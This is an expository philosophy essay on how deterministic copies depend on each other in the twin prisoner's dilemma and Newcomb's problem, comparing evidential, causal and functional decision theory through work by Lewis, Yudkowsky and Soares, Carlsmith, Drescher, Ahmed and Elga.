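# Logical and subjunctive dependence between deterministic copies

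## Background: two copies in a prisoner's dilemma

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, given what she believes and wants. One of its standard test cases is the twin prisoner's dilemma, a game that an agent plays once against a copy of herself. The two sit in separate rooms and cannot communicate. Each must cooperate or defect, and each cares only about her own payoff. In *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), two cooperators receive $1,000,000 each and two defectors receive $1,000 each. If only one defects, she receives $1,001,000 and the other receives nothing. The table lists the agent's payoff first.

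| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | $1,000,000 / $1,000,000 | $0 / $1,001,000 |
| **Agent defects** | $1,001,000 / $0 | $1,000 / $1,000 |

The dollars stand for utility, which measures how much an agent values an outcome, so an extra thousand dollars is worth the same to her whether she is rich or poor.

Two strangers with the payoffs in this table face an ordinary prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by defecting whatever the other does, but if both reason that way, they end up with a thousandth of what they could have had. In the twin case, each player runs a deterministic decision procedure, a rule that always returns the same choice for the same input. The input, or observation, is everything a player receives before choosing, including the rules of the game, the look of the room, and any label identifying her as player one or player two. Copies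 are physical systems that run the same decision procedure, even if they look different or are made of different materials. If two copies also receive the same input, they make the same choice, even without communicating.

Copies are guaranteed to make the same choice only if they receive the same input. They share a policy, meaning a complete mapping from every possible input to a choice, but a policy can map different inputs to different choices. A deterministic procedure could cooperate on reading "player one" and defect on reading "player two", which would leave one copy with $1,001,000 and the other with nothing. For now, we assume that both copies see exactly the same thing.

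Much of the literature assumes something weaker than this. Yudkowsky and Soares say only that the agent and her twin know that they reason the same way, using the same considerations. Two people could fit that description and still choose differently, because one of them makes a mistake or because they resolve a close decision differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* treats the exact replica, who necessarily does the same thing, as the extreme case of a more general one, in which the partner is merely more likely to cooperate if the agent does. It also mentions experiments in which real identical and fraternal twins cooperated more often than strangers, though apparently not because they reasoned from their likeness. With a merely similar partner, all four cells of the table can occur, though some are less probable than others, whereas identical procedures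 and identical inputs rule out the two cells in which the players choose differently.

The puzzle is that the agent seems to have a strong reason to cooperate and a strong reason to defect. Because her copy makes the same choice she does, she will get $1,000,000 if she cooperates and $1,000 if she defects, which favors cooperating. But she has no way of moving her copy from one column of the table to the other, and defecting pays $1,000 more in both. If the copy cooperates, she gets $1,001,000 by defecting instead of $1,000,000, and if the copy defects, she gets $1,000 instead of nothing.

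Both sides accept the arithmetic but disagree about which comparison should guide her. If she compares cells within a column, one of the two is always a cell that cannot occur. The two cells on the diagonal can both occur, but comparing them lets her copy's choice vary with her own, even though nothing she does affects the other room.

### What an agent supposes when she supposes an act

The theories that disagree about this case agree on a good deal. All of them tell the agent to maximize expected utility, that is, to multiply the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the products. Yudkowsky and Soares, adapting a formula of Allan Gibbard and William Harper, write the expected utility of an act *a* as

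EU(*a*) = Σⱼ P(*a* ↪ *o*ⱼ ; *x*) · U(*o*ⱼ)

Here *o*₁, *o*₂, … are the possible outcomes, U(*o*ⱼ) is the utility of outcome *o*ⱼ, and *x* is what the agent has observed. P(*a* ↪ *o*ⱼ ; *x*) is the probability that *o*ⱼ comes about in the hypothetical for *a*, which is the picture of the world that the agent builds to evaluate *a* by supposing she does it.

The agent starts with a model of the world as she believes it to be. For each available act, she alters the model so that she performs that act, and calculates her expected utility in the altered model. She then performs the act with the highest expected utility. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the altered models to notes on scratch paper. The agent makes them from her beliefs and discards them afterwards, and she need not think of them as other worlds that exist somewhere.

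The formula does not settle which parts of the model should change along with the act. Each theory fills that gap differently, and for present purposes the way it fills the gap is what makes it the theory it is:

- Under evidential decision theory (EDT), the agent conditions her beliefs on the act, as if she had just learned that she performs it, and she cooperates, because news of her own cooperation is also news of her copy's.
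- Under causal decision theory (CDT), the agent changes the act and whatever the act causes while holding everything else fixed, and she defects, because her copy's choice is among the things she holds fixed.
- Under functional decision theory (FDT), which is Yudkowsky and Soares's own proposal, the agent changes the output of the decision function she is running, together with everything that depends on that output (they call the relation subjunctive dependence), and she cooperates, because her copy's choice changes too.

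The causal calculation uses a fixed probability *p* that the copy cooperates. Cooperating is then worth *p* × $1,000,000. Defecting is worth *p* × $1,001,000 + (1 − *p*) × $1,000, which equals *p* × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Defecting is therefore worth $1,000 more whatever *p* is, so the agent does not need to know *p*. Under EDT and FDT, this probability depends on which action the agent is considering. The copy is certain to cooperate if the agent cooperates and certain to defect if the agent defects, so the comparison is $1,000,000 against $1,000.

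EDT and FDT give the same figures here, but their reasoning differs and leads to different answers in other problems. In this one, neither theory holds the copy's choice fixed. The case for holding it fixed rests on the view, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, that a good decision aims at a good outcome and not at signs of one. On this view, when the act that promises good news differs from the act that does some good, the agent should prefer the second.

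EDT and CDT can disagree even when the other player is not an exact copy. The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* describes a prisoner's dilemma in which an agent is 80% confident that her partner will choose as she does. If both confess, each serves five years, and if both stay silent, each serves one. If only one confesses, the confessor goes free and the other serves eight. Conditional on confessing, the agent's expected sentence is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 0 = 4 years. Conditional on silence, it is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 8 = 2.4 years. EDT therefore recommends silence, while CDT recommends confessing because that shortens her sentence whatever her partner does.

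An exact copy with the same input does rule out the off-diagonal cells, in which one player confesses and the other keeps quiet. Against the 80% partner, a causal reasoner who confesses will find one time in five that the partner kept quiet, so when she imagines that cell, she is imagining something that might happen to her.

### The predictor in the copy's place

A second puzzle has the same structure, and philosophers had it in mind when they wrote much of their work on copies. The physicist William Newcomb invented it in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and contains $1,000, while box B is opaque and contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take both boxes ("two-boxing") or only box B ("one-boxing"). A predictor has already guessed what she will do and left, having put the million in box B if and only if the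 guess was that she would one-box. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, the predictor has been right 99% of the time.

CDT recommends two-boxing because taking box A adds $1,000 whether or not the million is already in the other box. EDT recommends one-boxing because the agent should expect 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 conditional on one-boxing, but only 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000 conditional on two-boxing. FDT also recommends one-boxing, on the ground that an accurate predictor must carry some representation of the agent's decision function. Yudkowsky and Soares describe this representation as a "twin" inside the predictor's mind. When the agent supposes a different output of her function, she also supposes a different prediction.

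The idea that a predictor is a kind of copy is much older than FDT. In *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, Lewis (1979) argued that a prisoner's dilemma is two Newcomb problems side by side, one for each prisoner. He first describes both puzzles with the same setup. Each prisoner faces a transparent box containing a thousand dollars. To "rat", Lewis's word for defecting, is to take the box. A prisoner who leaves it gets no reward for doing so, but his partner receives a million dollars. The payoffs are those in the table above.

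From one prisoner's point of view, three things are true:

1. I can take a thousand dollars or leave it.
2. I may also get a million, but nothing I do now has any effect on whether I get it.
3. I get the million if and only if you do not take your thousand.

Newcomb's problem has the same first two conditions, but its third is that I get my million if and only if someone predicts that I do not take my thousand. Whether the two problems are the same depends on whether this difference is real, and Lewis removes it step by step.

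The prediction can come before my choice, at the same moment, or even afterwards, as long as it meets the second condition, that my choice has no effect on it. Putting the prediction first only makes the story more vivid. Nobody has to make a prediction. It is enough that some process produces a result that *could* justify one, and that the million depends on that result. A machine could run the process and fill the box without anyone forming a belief about me.

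Lewis says the best example of such a process is simulation. Someone makes a replica of me, puts it in a replica of my situation, and watches whether it takes its thousand. Under the third condition, I then get my million if and only if my replica does not take its thousand. Lewis allows the replica to be an atom-for-atom duplicate, a working scale model, or a pattern of bits in a computer or beads on an abacus. But the easiest replica to find is another person in the same predicament, such as the prisoner next door. If he is the replica, the third condition is the same as it was at the start.

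The last step is the easiest to dispute, because a fellow prisoner is usually a poor replica, so Lewis calculates how good the replica has to be. Let *A* be my confidence that the process predicts correctly if I take the thousand, and *B* my confidence that it predicts correctly if I leave it. Let *t* be the value of the thousand and *m* the value of the million. By the evidential calculation, taking the thousand is worth *t* + (1 − *A*)*m*, because I then get the million only if the process predicts wrongly. Leaving it is worth *Bm*. Leaving it is therefore better when *A* + *B* is greater than 1 + *t*/*m*, which means the average of *A* and *B* must exceed (1 + *t*/*m*)/2. For a thousand and a million, that threshold is 0.5005. The two ways of reasoning therefore conflict even if my partner's choice predicts mine only slightly better than a coin toss would. An exact copy is the limiting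 case, in which *A* and *B* are both 1.

The argument also does not depend on the particular sums. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the table is a prisoner's dilemma whenever *m* > *t* > 0.

Woodward (2006), in *Why Prisoners' Dilemma is Not a Newcomb Problem*, rejects the equivalence outright, including the claim that a prisoner's dilemma is two Newcomb problems side by side. Susan Hurley and José Luis Bermúdez have both argued that the puzzles differ in important ways. One of Bermúdez's objections applies directly to copies. Newcomb's problem depends on the agent's confidence that the prediction will match her choice, and he argues that a situation in which she has this confidence is not a prisoner's dilemma. The objection has some merit, because a player who knows that only two of the four cells can occur is in a different position from someone facing a stranger. Perhaps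 the twin prisoner's dilemma should not be called a prisoner's dilemma. But whatever the game is called, the agent still has to choose, and her situation meets Lewis's three conditions: she can take a thousand, she cannot affect whether she gets a million, and she gets the million if and only if her copy declines the thousand.

Under the equivalence, an agent who one-boxes because the predictor is reliable should also cooperate with a copy, and vice versa, but this leaves open which choice is rational. Lewis was a two-boxer and held that it is rational to defect however alike the partners are, and however certain they are of deciding alike, because each would be betrayed or not regardless of what he did. He admitted that this view was controversial. Lawrence Davis had defended cooperation between partners who are alike because both are rational, but Lewis pointed out that partners might equally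 be alike in being prone to the same irrationality.

Leslie (1991) thinks that Lewis failed to accept the force of his own points. Leslie imagines an exact double in another half of the universe, who must throw a stone if Leslie throws one. If he wants a bird killed over there, he need only throw a stone in the right way over here. Leslie calls this "quasi-causing". He grants that it is not true causation but maintains that it is just as good a way to guarantee that things get done. Lewis could agree that the double's throw is certain given Leslie's own and still deny that this gives Leslie any reason to throw, since whether the bird dies does not depend causally on anything Leslie does. They disagree about whether some other kind of dependence can supply the reason.

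## Kinds of dependence between copies

Yudkowsky and Soares propose a candidate for this other kind of dependence and illustrate it with two calculators that are each computing 6288 + 1048. Someone who sees one display 7336 can be fairly sure that the other will too, though no signal passes between them. Yudkowsky and Soares allow that she can't be certain, because she might have imagined the number, or a cosmic ray might have struck a circuit. But if both calculators work correctly, their displays must match, because 6288 + 1048 has only one answer.

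The two displays are statistically dependent, because seeing one changes how likely the observer should think each number is on the other. They are also logically dependent, because the same arithmetic determines both outputs. They are not causally dependent, because prying open the first calculator and making it show 7337 does not change the second.

Yudkowsky and Soares add subjunctive dependence to these. When two physical systems compute the same function, the behavior of each subjunctively depends on that function. The name refers to the subjunctive mood, as in "if the function had returned something else, both systems would have behaved differently." Two calculators adding the same numbers are related in this way, and so are copies in the twin prisoner's dilemma, which run the same decision procedure on the same input. The dependence comes in degrees. A predictor with an imperfect model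 of the agent is like a calculator that sometimes malfunctions. Her prediction still depends on the agent's function, but less strongly.

Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish subjunctive dependence from mere correlation using two calculators, one in Paris and one in Tokyo, that are both pink by coincidence. If the owner in Paris had bought a green one, the one in Tokyo would still be pink. The example is almost too easy, since a single coincidence isn't much of a correlation, and the color of the Paris calculator is no evidence about the color of the one in Tokyo. In a harder version, one factory supplies both cities, with pink calculators one year and green ones the next. The color of one is then good evidence about the color of the other, but repainting the one in Paris would still not change the one in Tokyo.

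### Is a common cause enough?

The colors match because the same factory produced both, so the factory is a common cause. Copies usually have a common cause too, since somebody made one from the other or made both from the same template. The copying may therefore seem to explain the match without a new kind of dependence.

Yudkowsky and Soares grant that any two calculators on Earth probably share many historical causes. They then imagine two calculators performing the same calculation on different sides of the universe, one built by humans and the other by aliens who discovered the axioms of arithmetic independently. The displays still match. Two species might likewise develop the same decision theory independently. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that laws of nature or mathematical structures might explain the convergence, but that the relationship is not necessarily causal.

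Two systems can match in this way without one having been copied from the other. In the ordinary case, copying explains why both systems run the same procedure. It doesn't explain why that procedure returns "cooperate" rather than "defect" on this input, any more than a calculator factory's records explain why 6288 + 1048 is 7336.

One can test how much a common cause explains by checking whether its effects still carry information about each other once the cause is fully known. Usually they don't. A person who has read the factory's shipping orders learns nothing more about Tokyo by looking at a calculator in Paris. But suppose she also knows exactly how both calculators work and which keys their owners have pressed, and hasn't done the sum. She knows everything relevant about the causes, yet she still learns what Tokyo will show from seeing 7336 in Paris, because she hadn't worked out the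 arithmetic.

An agent facing her copy may have a complete description of her own procedure and still not know what it returns until she has finished deciding. A reasoner who could see every mathematical consequence at once would know both copies' choices from the procedure and the input, and so would learn nothing about one choice from the other. The best point in favor of the common-cause explanation seems to me to be that it is complete for someone who has already done all the computing. The agent whose decision is in question has not.

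### The scribe, and which way the dependence runs

A scribe in Paris writes down what a calculator shows. What she writes depends causally on the display. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, it also depends subjunctively on the display, because she would have written something different if the calculator had output something different. They conclude that causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence.

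This doesn't follow from their definition as stated, which concerns two systems that compute the same function. Most causes and effects don't do that. When a falling branch breaks a window, there is no function that both compute. The scribe's case shows only that her page would have been different if the display had been. If that is enough for subjunctive dependence, the term covers any case in which B would differ if A did, and causal dependence becomes a special case more or less by stipulation.

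The phrase "if the calculator had output something different" can mean that a fault changed its output or that the sum itself had a different answer. Suppose calculators in Paris and Tokyo both compute 6288 + 1048 and show 7336, and a scribe copies down the Paris result. If a cosmic ray made the Paris calculator show 7337, the scribe would write 7337, but the Tokyo calculator would still show 7336. If 6288 + 1048 were equal to 7337, which is impossible, both calculators would show 7337 and the scribe would write 7337.

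Yudkowsky and Soares explain this difference using the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's distinction between types and tokens. A token is a particular occurrence and a type is the general thing that occurs, so the word "banana" contains six letter tokens but only three letter types. An agent using CDT supposes a change in one token, her act in her own room, while an agent using FDT supposes a change in the type, and so in every place where the function runs.

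| Pair | Causal | Statistical | Logical | Subjunctive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two calculators on the same sum | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The same, built independently across the universe | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The scribe's page and the display | Yes | Yes | No | Only on the broad reading |
| Colors that match by coincidence | No | No | No | No |
| Colors that match because of one factory | No | Yes | No | No |

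The statistical column describes an observer who hasn't yet done the sum.

FDT does not need the special-case claim. It needs only that when the agent supposes a different output, the ordinary effects change too. They do, because the output determines what each copy does, and each copy's act then has its usual consequences. Where there are no copies or predictors, all of those consequences come from a single act, and FDT and CDT agree.

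In the scribe's case, the dependence runs in one direction, since changing the display changes her page but not the reverse. The dependence between two calculators working on the same sum has no such direction. One could describe them as depending on each other or as both depending on the function. Under the definition, both depend on the function, but Yudkowsky and Soares add in a footnote that they posit this logical object only to simplify the exposition. They remain agnostic about what sort of thing a computation is.

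The two descriptions lead to different predictions when something breaks. If each copy's choice depended directly on the other's, a cosmic ray that flipped one choice should affect the other room, but it doesn't. If both choices depend on the function, and each copy can also malfunction by itself, the fault stays where it happened. The second description is also simpler when there are many copies. With a thousand copies, it needs a thousand links to one function, whereas linking every pair takes 499,500.

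Dependence can again be partly directional when one system computes less than another. If one machine displays a sum and a second displays only whether that sum is even, an observer can infer the second display from the first but cannot infer the sum from "even". The asymmetry is only in what the observer can infer, and neither machine acts on the other.

The function description has drawbacks too. It makes physical events depend on something that has no location and that nothing physical can alter. It also assumes that we can tell which function a system is computing, which is less clear even for a calculator that shows every answer with its sign reversed. I still think it is the better of the two, mainly because of how it handles faults.

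### Writing on two whiteboards

Agreement between copies might matter to an agent in a way that it doesn't to a calculator. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith illustrates this with a twin prisoner's dilemma between two deterministic AI programs. Each is in a simulated room with a whiteboard and markers, and both receive exactly the same input, so whatever one writes, the other writes too. This holds even if the rooms are light-years apart, too far for a signal to cross between them in time. A program that wants a certain sentence to appear on the distant board only has to write it on its own. If someone offered it ten million dollars to make the two boards differ, it would fail, however hard it tried to be unpredictable.

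Tossing a coin inside the simulation wouldn't help, because the simulation is the same in both rooms and the coin would land the same way. A truly random coin from outside could land differently, but then the programs would receive different inputs, unlike in the case Carlsmith describes.

Carlsmith calls this a kind of control. He claims that the agent can pick, on a whim, what will appear on the distant board and can count on getting it, but not that writing on one board causes the writing on the other. This is close to Leslie's quasi-causing, and Carlsmith draws the same practical lesson. An agent who wants the million should cooperate, and a theory on which she should defect leaves out a real feature of her situation.

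One reply is that "control" is a misleading name for a correlation. Two atoms that start with the same velocity in identical surroundings will keep moving alike, but nobody says that one steers the other. A causal decision theorist can also give Carlsmith the answer Lewis could give Leslie, that being certain about the distant board is not the same as influencing it.

The comparison with atoms leaves out that the agent chooses her words for the sake of what will appear elsewhere. Many correlations break down when someone tries to use them this way. A barometer's needle and the weather nearly always agree, but pushing the needle to "fair" won't bring out the sun. The whiteboard is more like a lever in this respect. The correlation between the two whiteboards survives every attempt to exploit it, because both copies are making the same attempt.

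But a lever works in one direction, whereas if the agent controls what her copy writes, her copy equally controls what she writes. Carlsmith accepts this and says that neither is really the other's puppet. Such complete mutual control is odd, and the symmetry suggests that something the two have in common does the controlling. The causal theorist's reply also still stands. The agent can rely on a correlation that can't be broken, but it takes a further argument to show that this gives her a reason to act on it.

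### Choosing in a deterministic world

Another objection is that neither copy has a choice. If the program and its input already determine what both copies will do, it seems pointless to ask what either should do.

In *Good and Real* (2006), the computer scientist Gary Drescher tried to show that genuine choices can exist in a purely mechanical and even deterministic universe. On his account, choosing is a mechanical process in which the agent examines what would be the case if she took this or that action, then selects an action according to her preferences about the results. Clark's review of the book quotes Drescher's comparison with a motor. Saying that an agent didn't really choose because the outcome was already determined is like saying that a motor didn't really exert force because its motion was already determined. In both cases the process took place, and the outcome came about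 through it.

Compatibilism is the view that free choice can exist in a deterministic world, and philosophers have defended it at length. *Determinism and Inevitability* (Steward 2006) examines Daniel Dennett's attempt to make determinism look less threatening to free agency.

*Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation*, a talk by Drescher (2009), describes a simulated world whose program fixes everything that happens. An agent in this world stands between some fruit and a cliff. It works out that moving right would get it the fruit and moving left would take it over the edge, so it moves right. The program settled from the start that the agent would never move left, but the reason it never does is that it considers what would happen if it did. An agent that gave up deliberating because it believed nothing could change would get less of what it wanted, so anyone designing agents to achieve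 their goals would build in deliberation.

Most causal decision theorists can accept all of this, since the agent's movement causes it to get the fruit. Drescher goes further by defining a predicate P that is true of a total state of the universe if and only if the laws of physics imply that his right hand is raised a billion years after that state. If he now wishes that P had been true of the universe a billion years ago, he need only raise his hand. Raising it doesn't change the past or cause anything in it, but he claims to have exactly as much choice about whether P was true as about whether to raise his hand.

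Carlsmith makes a similar point on a shorter timescale. Someone copies an agent on Monday, and both copies choose whether to cooperate on Friday. Monday's state, together with the program and Friday's input, already implies what they will do. When the agent cooperates on Friday, she settles that Monday's state was one that leads to cooperation. If she later found an untouched backup from Monday and ran it on the same input, it would cooperate too. Carlsmith distinguishes controlling the past in this sense from changing it, which would require Monday to have been one way and then become another.

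A causal theorist can accept Drescher's account of the fruit but reject his account of the raised hand, because the fruit is an effect of the movement, while P's past truth is not an effect of any present action. Drescher needs a theory on which "what would be the case if I did this" includes more than the action's effects. He acknowledges in the talk that he has not presented one, and describes the book's theory as a sketch of something like a modified evidential view. Clark, a sympathetic reviewer, still found the idea of a non-causal link between means and ends counterintuitive after a first reading.

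Yudkowsky and Soares answer the charge that FDT agents are deluded about what they control by arguing that it applies to CDT agents too. In a deterministic world, a CDT agent compares several imagined actions though she can take only one, just as an FDT agent compares several imagined outputs of a function that can return only one on a given input. Any principled objection to the FDT agent's control over her function's output would therefore also imply that the CDT agent doesn't control her own act.

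That argument works against someone who thinks determinism abolishes choice. It is less effective against a causal theorist who thinks choice survives, because two kinds of impossibility are involved, a distinction drawn in a reader's comment beneath Drescher's talk. Determinism makes it impossible for the past, the laws and a different act to occur *together*, but it doesn't follow that the different act is impossible in itself. With another past, the agent would have done something else. But no past could make the same function return a different output for the same input.

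### Why the agent cannot look up the answer

The same difference gives rise to a sharper objection. Defenders of cooperation exclude the two cells of the table in which the copies choose differently, because those outcomes are impossible. But only one cell is consistent with the program and its input, so if the program in fact defects, mutual cooperation is impossible too. Defenders therefore need to explain why the agent should exclude the first two cells but keep mutual cooperation.

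A compatibilist can answer that the agent excludes the outcomes she can rule out before she decides. She can know that she and her copy will choose the same action without knowing which action it will be. To rule out mutual cooperation as well, she would have to know what her procedure returns, and she learns that by deciding.

Telling an agent what her program will do changes the input it runs on. Suppose a mathematician proves on Thursday that the program will defect on Friday's input, then gives the agent the proof on Friday. Her input now includes the proof, so it is no longer the input the proof was about. The mathematician could try to prove what she will do given an input that includes the proof, but if her procedure is to do the opposite of whatever anyone proves to her, no correct proof of that kind exists. A less contrary agent could receive a correct proof, though it would be correct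 only because of how her procedure responds to reading it. If the agent tries to find the answer herself by working through her own procedure on her present input, she is deliberating.

This also answers an argument that the agent should defect whether or not her choice is already determined. On this argument, if her choice is determined, it doesn't matter what she seems to choose, and if it isn't, she does better by defecting. The first claim is false, because in a deterministic world her apparent choosing is the computation that settles whether both copies get $1,000,000 or $1,000.

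The compatibilist answer explains why the agent may treat both remaining cells as open while she deliberates, but not what she is supposing when she supposes the one that is in fact impossible. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves regard the lack of a satisfactory account of this as the main drawback of FDT relative to CDT.

### Which copy is choosing?

Soares thinks the whiteboards seem stranger than they are because Carlsmith takes "you" to refer to one of the two physical systems. In notes addressed to Carlsmith, he argues that when two copies are in identical situations, there is no fact about which of them is you beyond the physical facts about both rooms. In his view, you are both copies until they observe different things. So when you write on the board, you write in two places, and no influence has to travel between them.

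Soares also separates the whole person from her decision procedure. Another system must duplicate the agent's entire mind to produce the same drawing on a distant whiteboard, but it only needs to run the same decision procedure to make the same choice in a simple game. That procedure is much smaller than a whole mind, and people who otherwise have little in common can share it. Soares's example is a stag hunt, a game in which two hunters do best by hunting a stag together, though each could settle for a hare alone. If he and Carlsmith both recognize the game and do the same calculation, they will make the same choice. Soares would say that the calculation controls both of them and that neither controls the other.

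In his talk, Drescher applies a similar idea to two players in a prisoner's dilemma who aren't copies. He stipulates that both players will find the correct answer and that both know this. Each can then predict the other's choice by working out the correct answer herself, as she could predict someone's answer to an addition problem by doing the addition. He concludes that they should cooperate, though he knows of no fully satisfactory treatment of players whose rationality is more limited.

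Carlsmith replied that Soares's way of talking was coherent but that he still identified with his whole self. If his decision procedure were also running in a squid-like creature ten light-years away, he would feel as if he controlled something other than himself. Both allowed that they might disagree only about how to use the word "you".

I think someone can accept every physical fact Soares mentions and still hold that one located person is choosing. The word "here" refers to a particular room even if there is a room exactly like it elsewhere and nobody inside can tell which one they are in. "I" may work the same way, with each copy using it to refer to herself. The twin prisoner's dilemma seems to need this kind of reading, because each copy cares only about her own payoff. If "you" referred to both copies, "your own payoff" would not refer to either player's money in particular. This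 hardly matters while the copies act alike, since they receive the same amount, but it would matter if one could gain at the other's expense.

Soares holds that the agent never had a separate choice to hold fixed, because one procedure was choosing in both rooms. If the chooser is instead a person in one of the rooms, the other player is someone else, whose body she cannot move, and it at least makes sense for her to treat that player's choice like any other fact about the world.

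## Holding the other copy's choice fixed: the causal answer

Causal decision theorists do treat the other player's choice like any other fact about the world, and their argument for defecting depends on it. Applied to the twin prisoner's dilemma, the argument runs as follows:

1. The copy either cooperates or defects.
2. Nothing the agent does now affects which.
3. Whichever the copy does, the agent gets $1,000 more by defecting.
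4. If one option does better than another in every possible state of some matter the agent can't affect, she should prefer it.

So she should defect. Philosophers call premise 4 the dominance principle, and say that the better option dominates the other.

The principle gives bad advice without the phrase "can't affect". A student might reason that she will either pass her exam or fail it, and that in both cases she would rather have spent the evening at the cinema, so she should go. This reasoning fails because whether she passes depends on whether she studies. In *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, the philosopher Adam Elga (2021) rules it out by requiring the agent to be certain that she has no present influence over which state obtains.

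Someone who cooperates can accept the first three premises. She disputes premise 4 because it lets her hold her copy's act fixed while she varies her own, only because she can't causally affect it. She thinks the copy's act is tied to hers in a way that invalidates the comparison, just as passing is tied to studying.

A defender of FDT can add that dominance isn't a neutral test. It compares what the agent would get from each option in a given state, which depends on how she builds her hypotheticals. Defecting does better in both columns only if she holds the copy's act fixed. If she lets it change with hers, the table has only one column, and cooperating does better. Each way of building hypotheticals has its own notion of dominance, so a causal theorist who appeals to dominance has already assumed that the copy's act is held fixed. But the FDT agent's one-column table is no more neutral.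 In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz thinks FDT's advice in such cases is insane, but admits that in one of them neither side can prove its judgment from neutral premises.

### What would have been different

A causal theorist therefore needs another reason to hold the copy's choice fixed, and usually appeals to what "if I had chosen otherwise" means in a deterministic world.

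Supposing that an agent chose differently can't mean supposing that only her choice differed, because the same past and laws can't lead to a different act. Pruss argues in *Causal Decision Theory and Determinism* (2010) that if she knew everything causally upstream of her choice, the question of how good the other option would be would have no answer. To get an answer, she has to suppose that something besides the choice was different too.

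Von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers (2022), in *Backtracking Counterfactuals*, describe the two ways to suppose that a deterministic agent acted differently. Lewis favored keeping the earlier conditions and supposing a local violation of the laws of nature, which he called a small miracle. The alternative is to keep the laws and suppose that the earlier conditions were different. This is called backtracking, because the supposed change runs back from the act to its causes.

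For copies, the two readings give opposite results. Suppose the agent defects and asks what would have happened if she had cooperated. On the small-miracle reading, the world is unchanged until a moment before her choice, when a single bit flips. It flips only in her machine, so the copy still defects and the agent gets nothing. On the backtracking reading, no law is broken, and the programmer wrote a slightly different program and loaded it into both machines. The copy therefore cooperates too, and the agent gets a million.

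CDT uses the small-miracle reading because it isolates an act's effects. In *Causal Decision Theory is false*, Ahmed explains Lewis's account with the example of Richard Nixon and a button on his washing machine. If Nixon didn't press the button, the nearest world in which he did matches ours until just beforehand, when perhaps one extra neuron fires in his brain. The ordinary laws then take over, and an hour later he has clean clothes. Since the two worlds share a past, the clean clothes are an effect of the button press. If Nixon were allowed to backtrack, he might also suppose that he had spilled something on his shirt that morning, and pressing the button would look like a way of having spilled it.

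This answer has a drawback when the agent is a copy. Yudkowsky and Soares object that CDT makes her imagine her act changing while her decision function behaves as before, which is impossible. Schwarz denies this. He says that when we consider what would happen if someone took one box, we consider a scenario in which her decision function outputs one-boxing. But if the function she shares with her copy returned "cooperate" on their common input, the copy would cooperate too. To keep the copy defecting, the causal theorist has to suppose that the agent's machine has malfunctioned or is running some other program. That could happen, but she would then no longer be a copy of the other player. Since she knows that she is one, she may reasonably ask why that scenario is relevant to her.

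Backtracking has its own troubles. One is that the past could have differed in several ways. Von Kügelgen and colleagues show this with three quantities governed by simple laws:

X = U₁, Y = X + U₂, Z = X + Y + U₃

The U's are background conditions. Suppose we observe X = 1, Y = 2 and Z = 2, so U₁ = 1, U₂ = 1 and U₃ = −1. What would Z have been if Y had been 3? On the small-miracle reading, we overwrite the law for Y, leave X at 1, and get Z = 3. On the backtracking reading, X and U₂ must add up to 3. If only U₂ changes, Z is again 3. If only X changes, Z is 4, and if both rise by 0.5, Z is 3.5.

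An agent with a copy is in the same position. She might trace her imagined cooperation back to the program both machines received, so that the copy cooperates too, or to something that happened only in her room, so that it doesn't. Backtracking supports cooperation only if she traces her choice to a common source, and the rule "change the past as little as possible" doesn't obviously require this.

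Some copies have no common source, as when two species independently develop the same decision procedure. Supposing that the agent's past was different doesn't change what such a copy chooses, so backtracking misses any dependence that doesn't come from shared history. Backtracking only requires the agent to suppose that she was running a different function or had received a different input, whereas FDT requires the stranger supposition that her function returned something it doesn't return.

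People use both readings in ordinary speech. Von Kügelgen and colleagues cite experiments in which people switched between them depending on context, and they consider backtracking suited to diagnosis and the other reading to different tasks. Schwarz, following Terry Horgan, allows that when a predictor is highly reliable there may be a backtracking sense in which someone who took one box would have found a million in it, but he adds that the other sense is still available. Ordinary usage therefore doesn't settle which sense a chooser should use.

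### Betting on the past and on the laws

Ahmed argues that the small-miracle reading leads an agent who follows CDT to choose a certain loss over a certain gain. In his example, Billy offers Suzie two bets on a proposition P, and she must take one of them by raising or lowering her hand. P is the proposition that the state of the world on Christmas Day, 10 million BC, together with the actual laws of nature, determines that Suzie will now lower her hand.

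| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| **Bet 1: raise hand** | wins $10 | loses $1 |
| **Bet 2: lower hand** | wins $1 | loses $10 |

Suzie is a determinist who believes she is free to take either bet. P concerns the remote past, and the nearest worlds in which she acts differently share that past with ours, so P keeps its truth value whichever hand movement she considers. Bet 1 is then $9 better whether P is true or false, and CDT recommends it. But if she raises her hand to take Bet 1, P was false and she loses $1, while if she lowers it to take Bet 2, P was true and she wins $1. Ahmed thinks it obvious that she should take Bet 2.

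The table has the same structure as the twins' table, with the past in place of the copy. The two outcomes that make Bet 1 look attractive by comparison, winning $10 and losing $10, can't occur, just as the copies can't choose differently. In this example, though, nobody is rewarding Suzie for being a certain kind of person. Two-boxers often explain their poor results in Newcomb's problem by saying that the predictor enriches the irrational, but that explanation doesn't apply here because there is no predictor.

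A causal theorist could accept the loss and say that Suzie was unlucky in her past. Elga makes this harder by combining a problem like Suzie's with one in which the causal theorist does not want to respond that way. In both, the agent must raise her hand or keep it down. Let D be the proposition that some particular deterministic laws hold without exception, and suppose her evidence makes D more likely than not. Let H be the proposition that the world at the start of 1900 was in a state from which those laws lead to her raising her hand now.

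In the first problem, "Betting on the laws", raising her hand endorses D and keeping it down denies D. She gets 1 unit of utility if she is right and 0 otherwise. Since she thinks D is probable and can't influence the laws, it seems she should raise her hand. In the second, "Newcomb on the past", she gets a large amount M if H is true and a small amount T for keeping her hand down. She can't influence the world in 1900 either, so by the dominance principle she should keep her hand down.

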